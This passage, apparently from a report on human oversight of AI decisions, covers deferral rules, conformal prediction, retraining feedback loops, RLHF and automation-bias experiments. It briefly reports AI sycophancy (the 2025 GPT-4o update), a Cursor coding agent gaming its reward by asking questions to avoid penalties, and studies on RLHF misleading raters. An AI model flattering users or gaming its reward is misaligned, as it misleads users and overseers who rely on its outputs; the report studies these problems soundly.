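These costs are invented, and a wrongful refusal could easily cost a family more than the cost of 20 reviews. Raising L to 200 lowers the threshold to 4.8%. The threshold stays above 3.8% however high L goes, because each correct suggestion that the reviewer overrides also costs L. For very costly errors, reducing f can therefore matter more than making reviews cheaper.

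A single L also implies that the two kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose instead that L is 20 for a wrongful refusal and 5 for a wrongful grant. With the same imperfect reviewer, a suggested refusal is worth reviewing when p is above about 11%, but a suggested grant only when p is above about 48%. The office would then review many refusals and almost no grants, which seems sensible if its values for L are right.

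Lonkar's *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a similar loss-sensitive rule for invoices and bank statements, and accounts for how effective human review is. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) instead assumes, as a deliberate simplification, that reviewers are always right. An office that made this assumption would set its threshold at 5% and send caseworkers every claim between 5% and 13.5%, where their reviews cost more than they save.

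### Learning to defer

Learning to defer adds an estimate of the person's accuracy. David Madras and co-authors developed the idea in 2018, and in 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag found a way to train the model and the deferral rule together that has the right optimum in theory. As Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, set it out, the system should defer when

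P(the person is right | x) > P(y₁|x),

that is, when the person is more likely to be right about this case than the model. Training requires past cases with both the person's answer and the correct one.

If a caseworker decides without seeing the model's suggestion, and errs at the same rate e whatever the model would have suggested, then m = f = e and the inequality above simplifies to p > e + k/L. If reviews are free, the office should defer to the caseworker whenever the caseworker is more accurate than the model. If caseworkers err on 8% of claims and k/L is 5%, the office should defer when p exceeds 13%.

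People are useful here mainly because they know things the model doesn't. However, Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rule without access to the person's extra information cannot, in general, pick the right cases to defer. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a certain type of claim, and caseworkers check these claims by phoning the employer. Half the employers answer, and the caseworkers are then right 98% of the time; otherwise they are right 50% of the time. Their average is 74%, so the system never defers to them. If it could predict which employers would answer, it would defer those claims and accuracy would rise to 89%.

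*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks an expert for input instead of handing over the whole case. It has a rule for when to consult the expert and a second model that takes the expert's input as additional information. In the office, the caseworker would report what the employer said, and the second model would combine that with the file. This uses more of what the person and the model each know, but the person no longer makes the decision.

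A person's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the person's recent results and defers less when accuracy drops. In an image-labelling test with a simulated expert, modelled on a real annotator whose accuracy fell sharply, the system raised combined accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gain was similar when they replayed that annotator's actual answers, but they have not tested the system with working clinicians.

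They acknowledge that the system receives the person's results only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring, it cannot detect that the person has recovered. It also takes over more cases whenever it rates the person as unreliable, which reduces oversight when its own errors would go unchecked.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, replaces the single suggestion with a set of outputs that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. In the common "split" version, developers take n labelled cases that the model did not train on and score each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct output. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q. For a new case x, the set includes every output y with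 1 − P(y|x) ≤ q.

With 199 cases, q is the 190th lowest score. If q is 0.7, the set includes every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a claim 80% for grant and 20% for refuse, the set is {grant}. If it gives 60% and 40%, the set contains both outcomes, and the office can send the claim to a caseworker. This works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the new claims must resemble the 199 cases.

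Because 95% is an average, the error rate can be higher among the claims nobody checks, which are those with a single outcome in their set. In a two-option decision, a set with both outcomes always contains the right one, so every failure falls on the single-outcome claims. If 200 of the 1,000 claims get both outcomes, the 50 expected failures all lie among the other 800, an error rate of about 6%. Results also differ by type of case. In simulations for *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), a method adjusted for rare classes improved decisions on the worst-served classes but slightly worsened them on the best-served ones.

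The sets can also go to the reviewer as advice. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. Still, it is unclear how a person should use the sets, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls their optimal use "underdefined". *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), which extends the approach to several experts, says earlier work found that experts did better when they had to choose from the set. Imposing that restriction in a high-risk system in the EU would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers can disregard the output.

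### Language models that ask for clarification

A chatbot or agent can ask its user a question in ordinary language, but nothing forces it to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten language models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when they were also given background documents. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026 standards, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

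Newer agents had a similar problem in a harder test. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) changed 300 database and software tasks by removing details that an agent needed, making them vague or contradicting them. The agent could ask a simulated human questions. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask about them, it solved 39.3%, and its questions covered 61% of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5.3%, and its questions covered 14% of the gaps. No model solved more than 10% of the software tasks when it had to ask.

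Some agents were confident in wrong beliefs and didn't notice that they were missing information. Others recognised that they were uncertain but made the error anyway, or asked broad questions that didn't address what was missing. The benchmark penalises irrelevant questions as well as failures to notice missing information, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training a smaller model on this measure improved both its questions and its results, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task, so the ability to ask at the right time is at least partly trainable.

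An agent can sometimes find the answer itself, for example in old emails. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model when it should stop looking. If the records contain the answer with probability r, and each search finds it with probability s when it is there, then after n failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

rs(1 − s)ⁿ / (1 − r + r(1 − s)ⁿ).

With r = 0.6 and s = 0.5, this falls from 30% at the start to 21% after one failure and 8% after three, by which point asking may well be cheaper. An agent that has other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while it continues. (Agents also ask permission to act, which a later section covers.)

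### Errors made with high confidence

Rules based on confidence fail mainly when the model is wrong but gives its output a high probability, because the case never reaches the reviewer. Suppose the office sends caseworkers the 200 claims with p above 13.5%, and 60 of those suggestions are wrong. Another 40 wrong suggestions are among the 800 claims that go through without review. If caseworkers miss half of the errors they see, they correct 30 and 70 remain. Even if they caught every error in the 200 claims, the other 40 would remain.

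If the model's probabilities are accurate, the office has knowingly accepted those 40 errors. A model is calibrated if, among claims to which it gives a 5% chance of error, about 5% are wrong. A model can be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated for a particular group. For example, a separate batch might contain 1,000 claims, each with a stated 5% risk of error, of which 50 are wrong. If 900 of the claims come from employees and 18 of those are wrong, the error rate for employees is 2%. The other 100 come from self-employed people, and 32 of those are wrong. All 100 should be reviewed, but none are, even though the model passes a calibration check on the whole batch.

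*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies automated judges that pass uncertain cases to a stronger model, and reports how many errors each judge made at 90% confidence or more. This count is useful, but it should be read alongside how often the judge is that confident, because a judge that is rarely confident makes few such errors but can also settle few cases alone. When the threshold for passing cases on was set with 384 labelled cases instead of 96, the typical share of cases passed on fell from 32% to 13%, and the error rate fell from 5.2% to 2.9%.

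Calibration can fail without warning when the data change. Most common classifiers learn the boundary between outputs but not which inputs are typical. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a model can't recognise a case unlike its training data unless developers add a separate detector. If a new law creates a type of income absent from the training data, the office's model may still return "refuse, 98%". The conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because the new claims don't resemble the ones used to set q.

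The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a system will hand over cases it cannot handle. The system may not detect that it has reached its limits, and even if it registers high uncertainty, it may have no mechanism for passing control to a person. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A rule that requests help when the system is uncertain about an obstacle does nothing if the system has detected no obstacle. For welfare systems, the EDPS recommends that the software identify complex cases, such as income records that conflict with the declared income, and alert an operator. A welfare office could do this with a fixed check that does not use the model's confidence.

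If 200 claims deserve a review but the caseworkers only have time for 50, staffing sets the threshold instead of the costs of error. The office should then rank claims by the expected gain from a review, which depends on L, m and f as well as p. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same limit in software, where agents can produce more code but the supply of human judgment stays finite. When several agents share one person, Wang and colleagues show that scoring each question separately isn't optimal, because answering one delays the others. Their method, which estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other, cut average costs by 18–31% in simulations compared with three standard rules.

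When the budget is tight, reviewers usually leave the cases the model is confident about until last. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), on correcting errors in two logic datasets, recommends reviewing such cases only if capacity allows. This order finds the most errors per hour, but an office that never reaches the end of the queue will not learn whether its model's confidence is justified. Even if the office checks 300 of these cases at random and finds no errors, their true error rate could still be about 1%.

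*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the effect of reviewing unflagged cases as well as those an AI flags, using US food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by also giving unflagged cases ordinary review. When the AI flagged all detectable errors, the figures were 21 and 27. In this simulation, more jurisdictions reached the target with 60% flagging and ordinary review than with full flagging alone.

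## How the model learns from its reviewers' answers

Whichever claims reach a caseworker, the answers also change the model when the benefits office retrains it on them.

### From a click to a new version

The office first has to store the caseworker's answer in a form that training can use. If the caseworker accepts the model's suggestion, the office stores that suggestion as the label. If the caseworker overrides it, the label is a correction, which here means the opposite outcome. If the caseworker chooses between two draft letters, the office would store the request, both drafts and the choice.

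When several people answer the same question, developers often combine the answers by majority vote. This helps only if each person is usually right. Suppose three caseworkers independently check a wrong suggestion and each has a 20% chance of missing the error. The majority then misses it about 10% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of missing it, the majority misses it about 90% of the time, so the extra reviewers make the label worse.

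Developers then retrain the model, test the new version and release it if it seems better. The labels often begin as machine output. Among the medical scan collections reviewed in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, 35% used AI-generated labels that experts refined, and 60% used manual labels.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took only 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the scoring: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is a, showing a suggestion scores 0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) on average, which is positive only when a is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers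 accepted them at a 28% higher rate. However, under this scoring an accepted suggestion gets 0.75 even if it contains a bug the programmer didn't notice.

### What one answer does to a classifier

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature of a claim x (income, rent and so on) by a weight and turns the total into a probability of refusal, P(refuse|x). Let y be 1 if the stored label is "refuse" and 0 if it is "grant". For each example, training changes the weights w as follows:

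w ← w + η (y − P(refuse|x)) x

Here η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Neural network training commonly starts from the same error term, y − P, and passes it back through the network's layers.

Suppose the model gives an 80% probability of refusal to a claim that the office should grant. If the caseworker overrides the model, y − P is −0.8, and the weights move towards granting such claims. If the caseworker accepts the refusal, y − P is +0.2, and the weights move further towards refusing such claims. So when a caseworker misses an error, the model becomes more confident in it. If the office only sends out claims the model is uncertain about, similar claims may stop reaching a caseworker once the model is confident enough.

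### A 2% override rate and a 10% error rate

The model is wrong on 100 of the office's 1,000 claims. Suppose caseworkers accept 80 of the wrong suggestions and override none of the correct ones:

| | Correct suggestions | Wrong suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 900 | 80 |
| Overridden | 0 | 20 |

The log contains 20 overrides, or 2%. A manager who mistakes this for the error rate will think the model is 98% accurate, when it is 90% accurate. The 80 missed errors go back into training as confirmed labels, and nothing in the log distinguishes them from the 900 correct ones.

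If p is now the model's overall error rate, m the miss rate and f the false-override rate, then:

- share of suggestions overridden = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f
- share of stored labels that are wrong = pm + (1 − p)f

With p = 0.1, m = 0.8 and f = 0, the override rate is 2% and 8% of the labels are wrong. A model that errs on 2% of claims, checked by perfect reviewers, would also produce a 2% override rate, but with no wrong labels. A higher override rate doesn't guarantee clean data either. If caseworkers miss half of the model's 100 errors in 1,000 claims and override 2% of its correct suggestions, they make 68 overrides and leave 68 wrong labels (50 missed errors and 18 correct suggestions overridden).

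The log is also a poor test for the next version of the model. The current model matches 980 of the 1,000 stored labels, while a perfect model would match only 920, because the other 80 are wrong. An office that tested new versions against the log would therefore reject the perfect model.

The effect of retraining on the 80 errors depends on which claims they involve. Suppose all 100 wrong suggestions are refusals of eligible people with foreign income, and the model cannot distinguish these claims from one another. The training data then contains 80 "refuse" labels and 20 "grant" labels for them, so the new version will estimate the chance of refusal at about 80% and suggest refusing again. If caseworkers had caught more than half of the errors, the new version would have suggested granting the claims. Rubber-stamping can also reinforce itself if managers take the low override rate as a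 reason to allow less time per file and caseworkers then miss a larger share of errors.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop that could arise with AI agents, but they have not tested it experimentally. A tired overseer approves quickly, developers count the approval as success, and training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which lead to more quick approvals.

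Training on real outcomes instead of clicks might not solve the problem, because decisions can change the outcomes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that a predictive-policing model can start unbiased and become biased, because its predictions lead to the arrests it next trains on. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a milder version in which each decision pushes the outcome 20% in its own direction. The retrained model also starts unbiased, then drifts until its errors settle at about 0.2, in opposite directions for the two groups. In the office, there is no sign of the mistake when a claimant is wrongly refused and never appeals.

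### Editing labels instead of making them

The 80% miss rate is invented, but several experiments have compared people who review machine-made labels with people who label from scratch. In a preregistered study, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) asked 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Some worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by a language model. Five people tagged each of 200 excerpts from New York, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

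Without help, the crowd chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the workers saw the suggestions, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The tag for people who based their decisions on data went from 4 uses to 19. The workers were more confident but no faster, although rating the suggestions took some of their time. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as before, so inattention doesn't seem to explain the change.

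The researchers used both sets of labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unwarranted tags, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those made with its help. The model's answers had not improved between the two tests. Testing the office's model against its own log has the same problem. The unaided labels were not necessarily right, because the task was subjective.

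In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators working for Google marked errors in machine translations, either from scratch or by editing marks from an automatic system. When they started from the automatic marks, their results agreed better with reference marks that people had made and then rechecked without machine help. Because no machine had influenced the reference, this agreement is better evidence of a benefit than agreement between people who all saw the same suggestions. The translators kept only about 48% of the automatic marks unchanged and added many that the system had missed. Editing the automatic marks saved 12% of their time in one language pair and 2% in the other.

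Even so, when the researchers planted false error marks, the professional translators left 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. One translator left 78.8% unchanged. An average miss rate can therefore hide a reviewer whose labels are almost useless as confirmation.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger randomised test in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Contrary to their expectations, starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three correct ones had no meaningful effect on later answers, and neither did a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants.

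People made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value for each figure they rejected. They missed more errors but also overrode fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy was no lower (68% with the requirement, 66% without). An office that makes caseworkers justify overrides but not acceptances might see the same shift, and the model would then look better in its log.

The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on what to count. For one figure that was correct but looked wrong, only 21% of answers were right. Review therefore removes some types of error more often than others. In the benefits office, it would tend to remove typing mistakes from the training data but leave in misreadings of the eligibility rules.

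Frequent editing doesn't prove independence either. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, annotators accepted only 24.2% of the suggested segments unchanged, but deleted none. They may have been adjusting a structure they wouldn't have chosen themselves. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), a study of labelling sentence meaning, found that annotators partly used and improved 65% of the final annotation sets, and that saving time was not the best argument for the method.

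### When raters prefer the convincing answer

For open-ended tasks, developers often train a separate reward model on people's preferences and then train the language model to produce answers that it scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the reward model gives answer A to request x a score r(x, A) and fits the scores so that

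P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

Training raises the score of the answer a rater chose and lowers the score of the other. The change is larger when the existing scores made that choice unlikely. If raters prefer answer A 60% of the time, its score ends up about 0.41 higher than the other answer's, whether A was better or only more pleasant.

The next stage can amplify a small bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In their idealised version of training, the probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. If an agreeable and a truthful answer start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the agreeable one, a β of 5 raises the agreeable answer's probability from 50% to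 about 88%.

They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user signals a false belief. For roughly 30–40% of these prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the false belief. They have not tested this, but it is a reason to have someone else rate the answers.

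Preference models can introduce errors beyond those of the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested these models on pairs of answers built to isolate features such as flattery, and their preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Correcting one bias can also cause other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which reducing a preference for long answers more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted a longer one.

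People often cite an older experiment as evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead their raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge answers about passages averaging some 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). After RLHF, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, with one reward model, and 70.2%, up from 46.7%, with another.

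Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training setup. The software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model never received the passage. With a newer model and these faults fixed, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human raters, so the question is still partly open, but the original increases are no longer good evidence about ordinary training. Raters in the original study still accepted more than 40% of wrong answers before this training began, so labels made in three minutes may be unreliable.

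Systems in use provide better evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably contributed to this behavior. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company launched the update because trial users liked it. User approval is a weak check on a model trained partly on user ratings.

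Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's coding agent learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A model can therefore ask a question to avoid a bad score rather than because it is uncertain.

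### Safeguards for the training data

The most useful safeguard is to have people label a random sample of cases blind, without seeing the model's suggestion. If caseworkers decided 400 random claims this way and were always right, the office could estimate the model's error rate to within about three percentage points. But if caseworkers independently err on 8% of claims and the model is wrong on 10%, they will disagree with it on 16.4%, which overstates the model's error rate.

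Using several independent raters reduces this problem. If three caseworkers each err on 8% of claims, their majority vote is wrong on about 2%. Alternatively, one caseworker can decide each claim without seeing the model's answer, and a senior colleague can settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model. This takes about 66 extra decisions instead of 800 and misses only the model errors that the first caseworker also made. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling what texts reveal about their authors, likewise showed annotators the model's output only after they had answered themselves.

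The office should also record whether the suggestion was visible and whether the caseworker opened the file. It can then leave out of the training data any suggestions that the caseworker accepted without opening the file. It shouldn't train on overrides alone, though, because every example would contradict the current model, including on types of claim the model usually gets right.

Finally, the office needs test data labelled by people who have not reviewed the model's suggestions. In *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks for Tumors*, for example, radiologists corrected AI-drawn outlines for the 14 training patients, but two experts outlined the tumours of the 8 test patients from scratch. For preference data, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends concrete criteria such as "accurate" and "complete" instead of "helpful", which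 raters interpret in different ways.

Article 15 of the AI Act, which sets the duty on feedback loops, does not mention any of these measures. Blind labels help meet that duty most directly, because the model's output has not influenced them. Leaving out acceptances that reviewers gave without opening the item also weakens the loop, and untouched test data can reveal a bias that retraining has carried forward. Extra raters help only if they label without seeing the model's output.

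The law doesn't specify how many blind labels are enough or how many people should give them, and it doesn't expressly require a record of whether the suggestion was visible. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose, since a label can stay in the training data for years. The duty on feedback loops falls on the provider, but it is usually the office that knows whether anybody opened the file. A software company that retrains on the office's decisions would need to get that record from the office along with the labels.

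## Why reviewers accept wrong suggestions: the experiments

Researchers insert suggestions they know to be wrong, called planted errors, and measure how often reviewers miss them. Doctors and teachers accept many planted errors, including some in cases that the doctors would have got right on their own. The reason is harder to establish, because several causes would produce the same click on "accept".

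### How a wrong refusal gets through

Suppose the model wrongly suggests refusing a claimant whose payslips show an income below the limit, and the caseworker accepts. If the cause is automation bias, the caseworker trusts the suggestion and skips the payslips, or reads them but gives the suggestion more weight. If vigilance has declined, the caseworker would have caught the error at nine in the morning but misses it after three hours of similar files. Rare errors have a related effect, because someone who has just seen forty correct suggestions doesn't expect the next one to be wrong. Under time pressure, the caseworker doesn't get to the payslips at all.

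Looking harder doesn't help when caseworkers have no independent information to check the suggestion against, for example because the payslips are missing from the file or they don't know the rule on seasonal income. Employers' incentives can also discourage caseworkers from correcting an error they have found, for example if an override needs a manager's signature or lowers the number of claims closed that day. The EDPS adds that operators may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to have been right, or feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on complex or specialised data.

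These causes can operate together, but they require different changes. More time per file does not help a caseworker whose file lacks the payslips. If the caseworker is afraid to override the suggestion, even a complete file does little.

Psychologists studied some of the reasons reviewers accept wrong suggestions long before machine learning. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people monitor a clock-like pointer for two hours, and they missed more of its occasional double jumps after the first half-hour. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked on cockpit automation, described automation bias as using a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". Jeremy Wolfe and co-workers reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 30% of targets when only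 1% of the images contained one, compared with 7% when half did.

A reviewer who accepts a wrong suggestion may still be following the best available strategy. Suppose a caseworker working alone is right on 80% of claims, the model is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the model is right on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of claims, and only the caseworker on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the model is right in 69% of their disagreements. A caseworker who can't tell which of their own judgments are strong will make the fewest errors by always accepting the model's suggestion, but will then catch none of its mistakes. If the model were right on 99% of claims, it would be right in 96% of the disagreements. The miss rate can therefore rise as a model improves, even if reviewers are just as careful as before.

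### Planted errors in medicine

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and co-workers, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Next to each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study in detail.

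| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The difference between the groups fits the idea that resisting a wrong suggestion takes independent knowledge. Readers also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, so the figures show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice and can't be used to estimate the miss rate in a clinic.

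*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps.

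The group with planted errors scored 14.0 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The raw averages were 84.9% and 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points. For the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, the raw difference was 14.4 points (90.5% against 76.1%) and the adjusted difference was 18.3. The loss is serious with or without the adjustment.

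Both versions probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they average over six cases and ChatGPT's advice was unaltered in three of them. If the whole loss came from the other three, physicians scored about 23 points lower on those cases on the raw score and 29 points lower on the first-choice diagnosis.

These physicians still over-relied on ChatGPT after training, so awareness of over-reliance, which Article 14 of the AI Act asks for, did not prevent it here. The training may still have helped, but this trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, tested a remedy for the same problem.

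### An AI that gets worse during the session

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, did measure what doctors could do alone. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe all the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but its suggestions, which the researchers had edited, were right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

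Half of the participants saw the suggestion before they heard the recording. The others answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. Making people judge first is a popular idea for keeping them mentally engaged, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of the wrong suggestions and accepted 42%. Anyone who had noticed that the suggestions were always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite each time.

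Judging first didn't help. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% correct, against 65% for the group that saw the suggestion first, though with 24 people in each group the size of this difference is uncertain. The judge-first group's unaided answers did not get significantly less accurate over the session. Their accuracy fell only after they saw the suggestions, when some of them replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This is hard to explain by tiredness or by a failure to examine the evidence, since they had just examined it and committed to an answer.

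Their confidence in their initial answers fell even though the answers were no worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. By the arithmetic above, this self-doubt was reasonable at first. But a listener who is right on 80% of recordings would disagree with the AI on about 26% of the first block and 80% of the last, a sign that the AI had become less reliable. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system.

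In the first block, people trusted the AI too little. It was right on nine of the ten recordings, but people using it averaged only 8.1 correct answers. They must have overridden about 10% of its correct suggestions if they never caught the wrong one, and about 21% if they always caught it. Within the same hour, the same people trusted the AI too much when it performed badly.

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. They accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong suggestions. But the judge-first group heard and saw the same mismatched files before the suggestion appeared, and their unaided accuracy stayed about the same, so the mismatch alone seems unlikely to explain the fall in their final accuracy. Another limitation is that the blocks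 always came in the same order. The AI's drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is also extreme, and a real failure might be slower and harder to notice.

### When following the suggestion pays

In the medical experiments, a wrong suggestion was wrong by everyone's standards, but in hiring and lending a suggestion can be good for the employer or lender and still discriminate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had first done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how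 one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They would mostly have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is good, but not automation bias.

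But the generic AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also pushed choices against Italians, while the fair AI failed to remove the existing nationality bias. An override rate close to half therefore does not prove that overseers have neutralised a biased system. A shift of a few percentage points is easy to dismiss in any one decision, but it always goes in the same direction, so over thousands of decisions it can change the outcome for a whole group.

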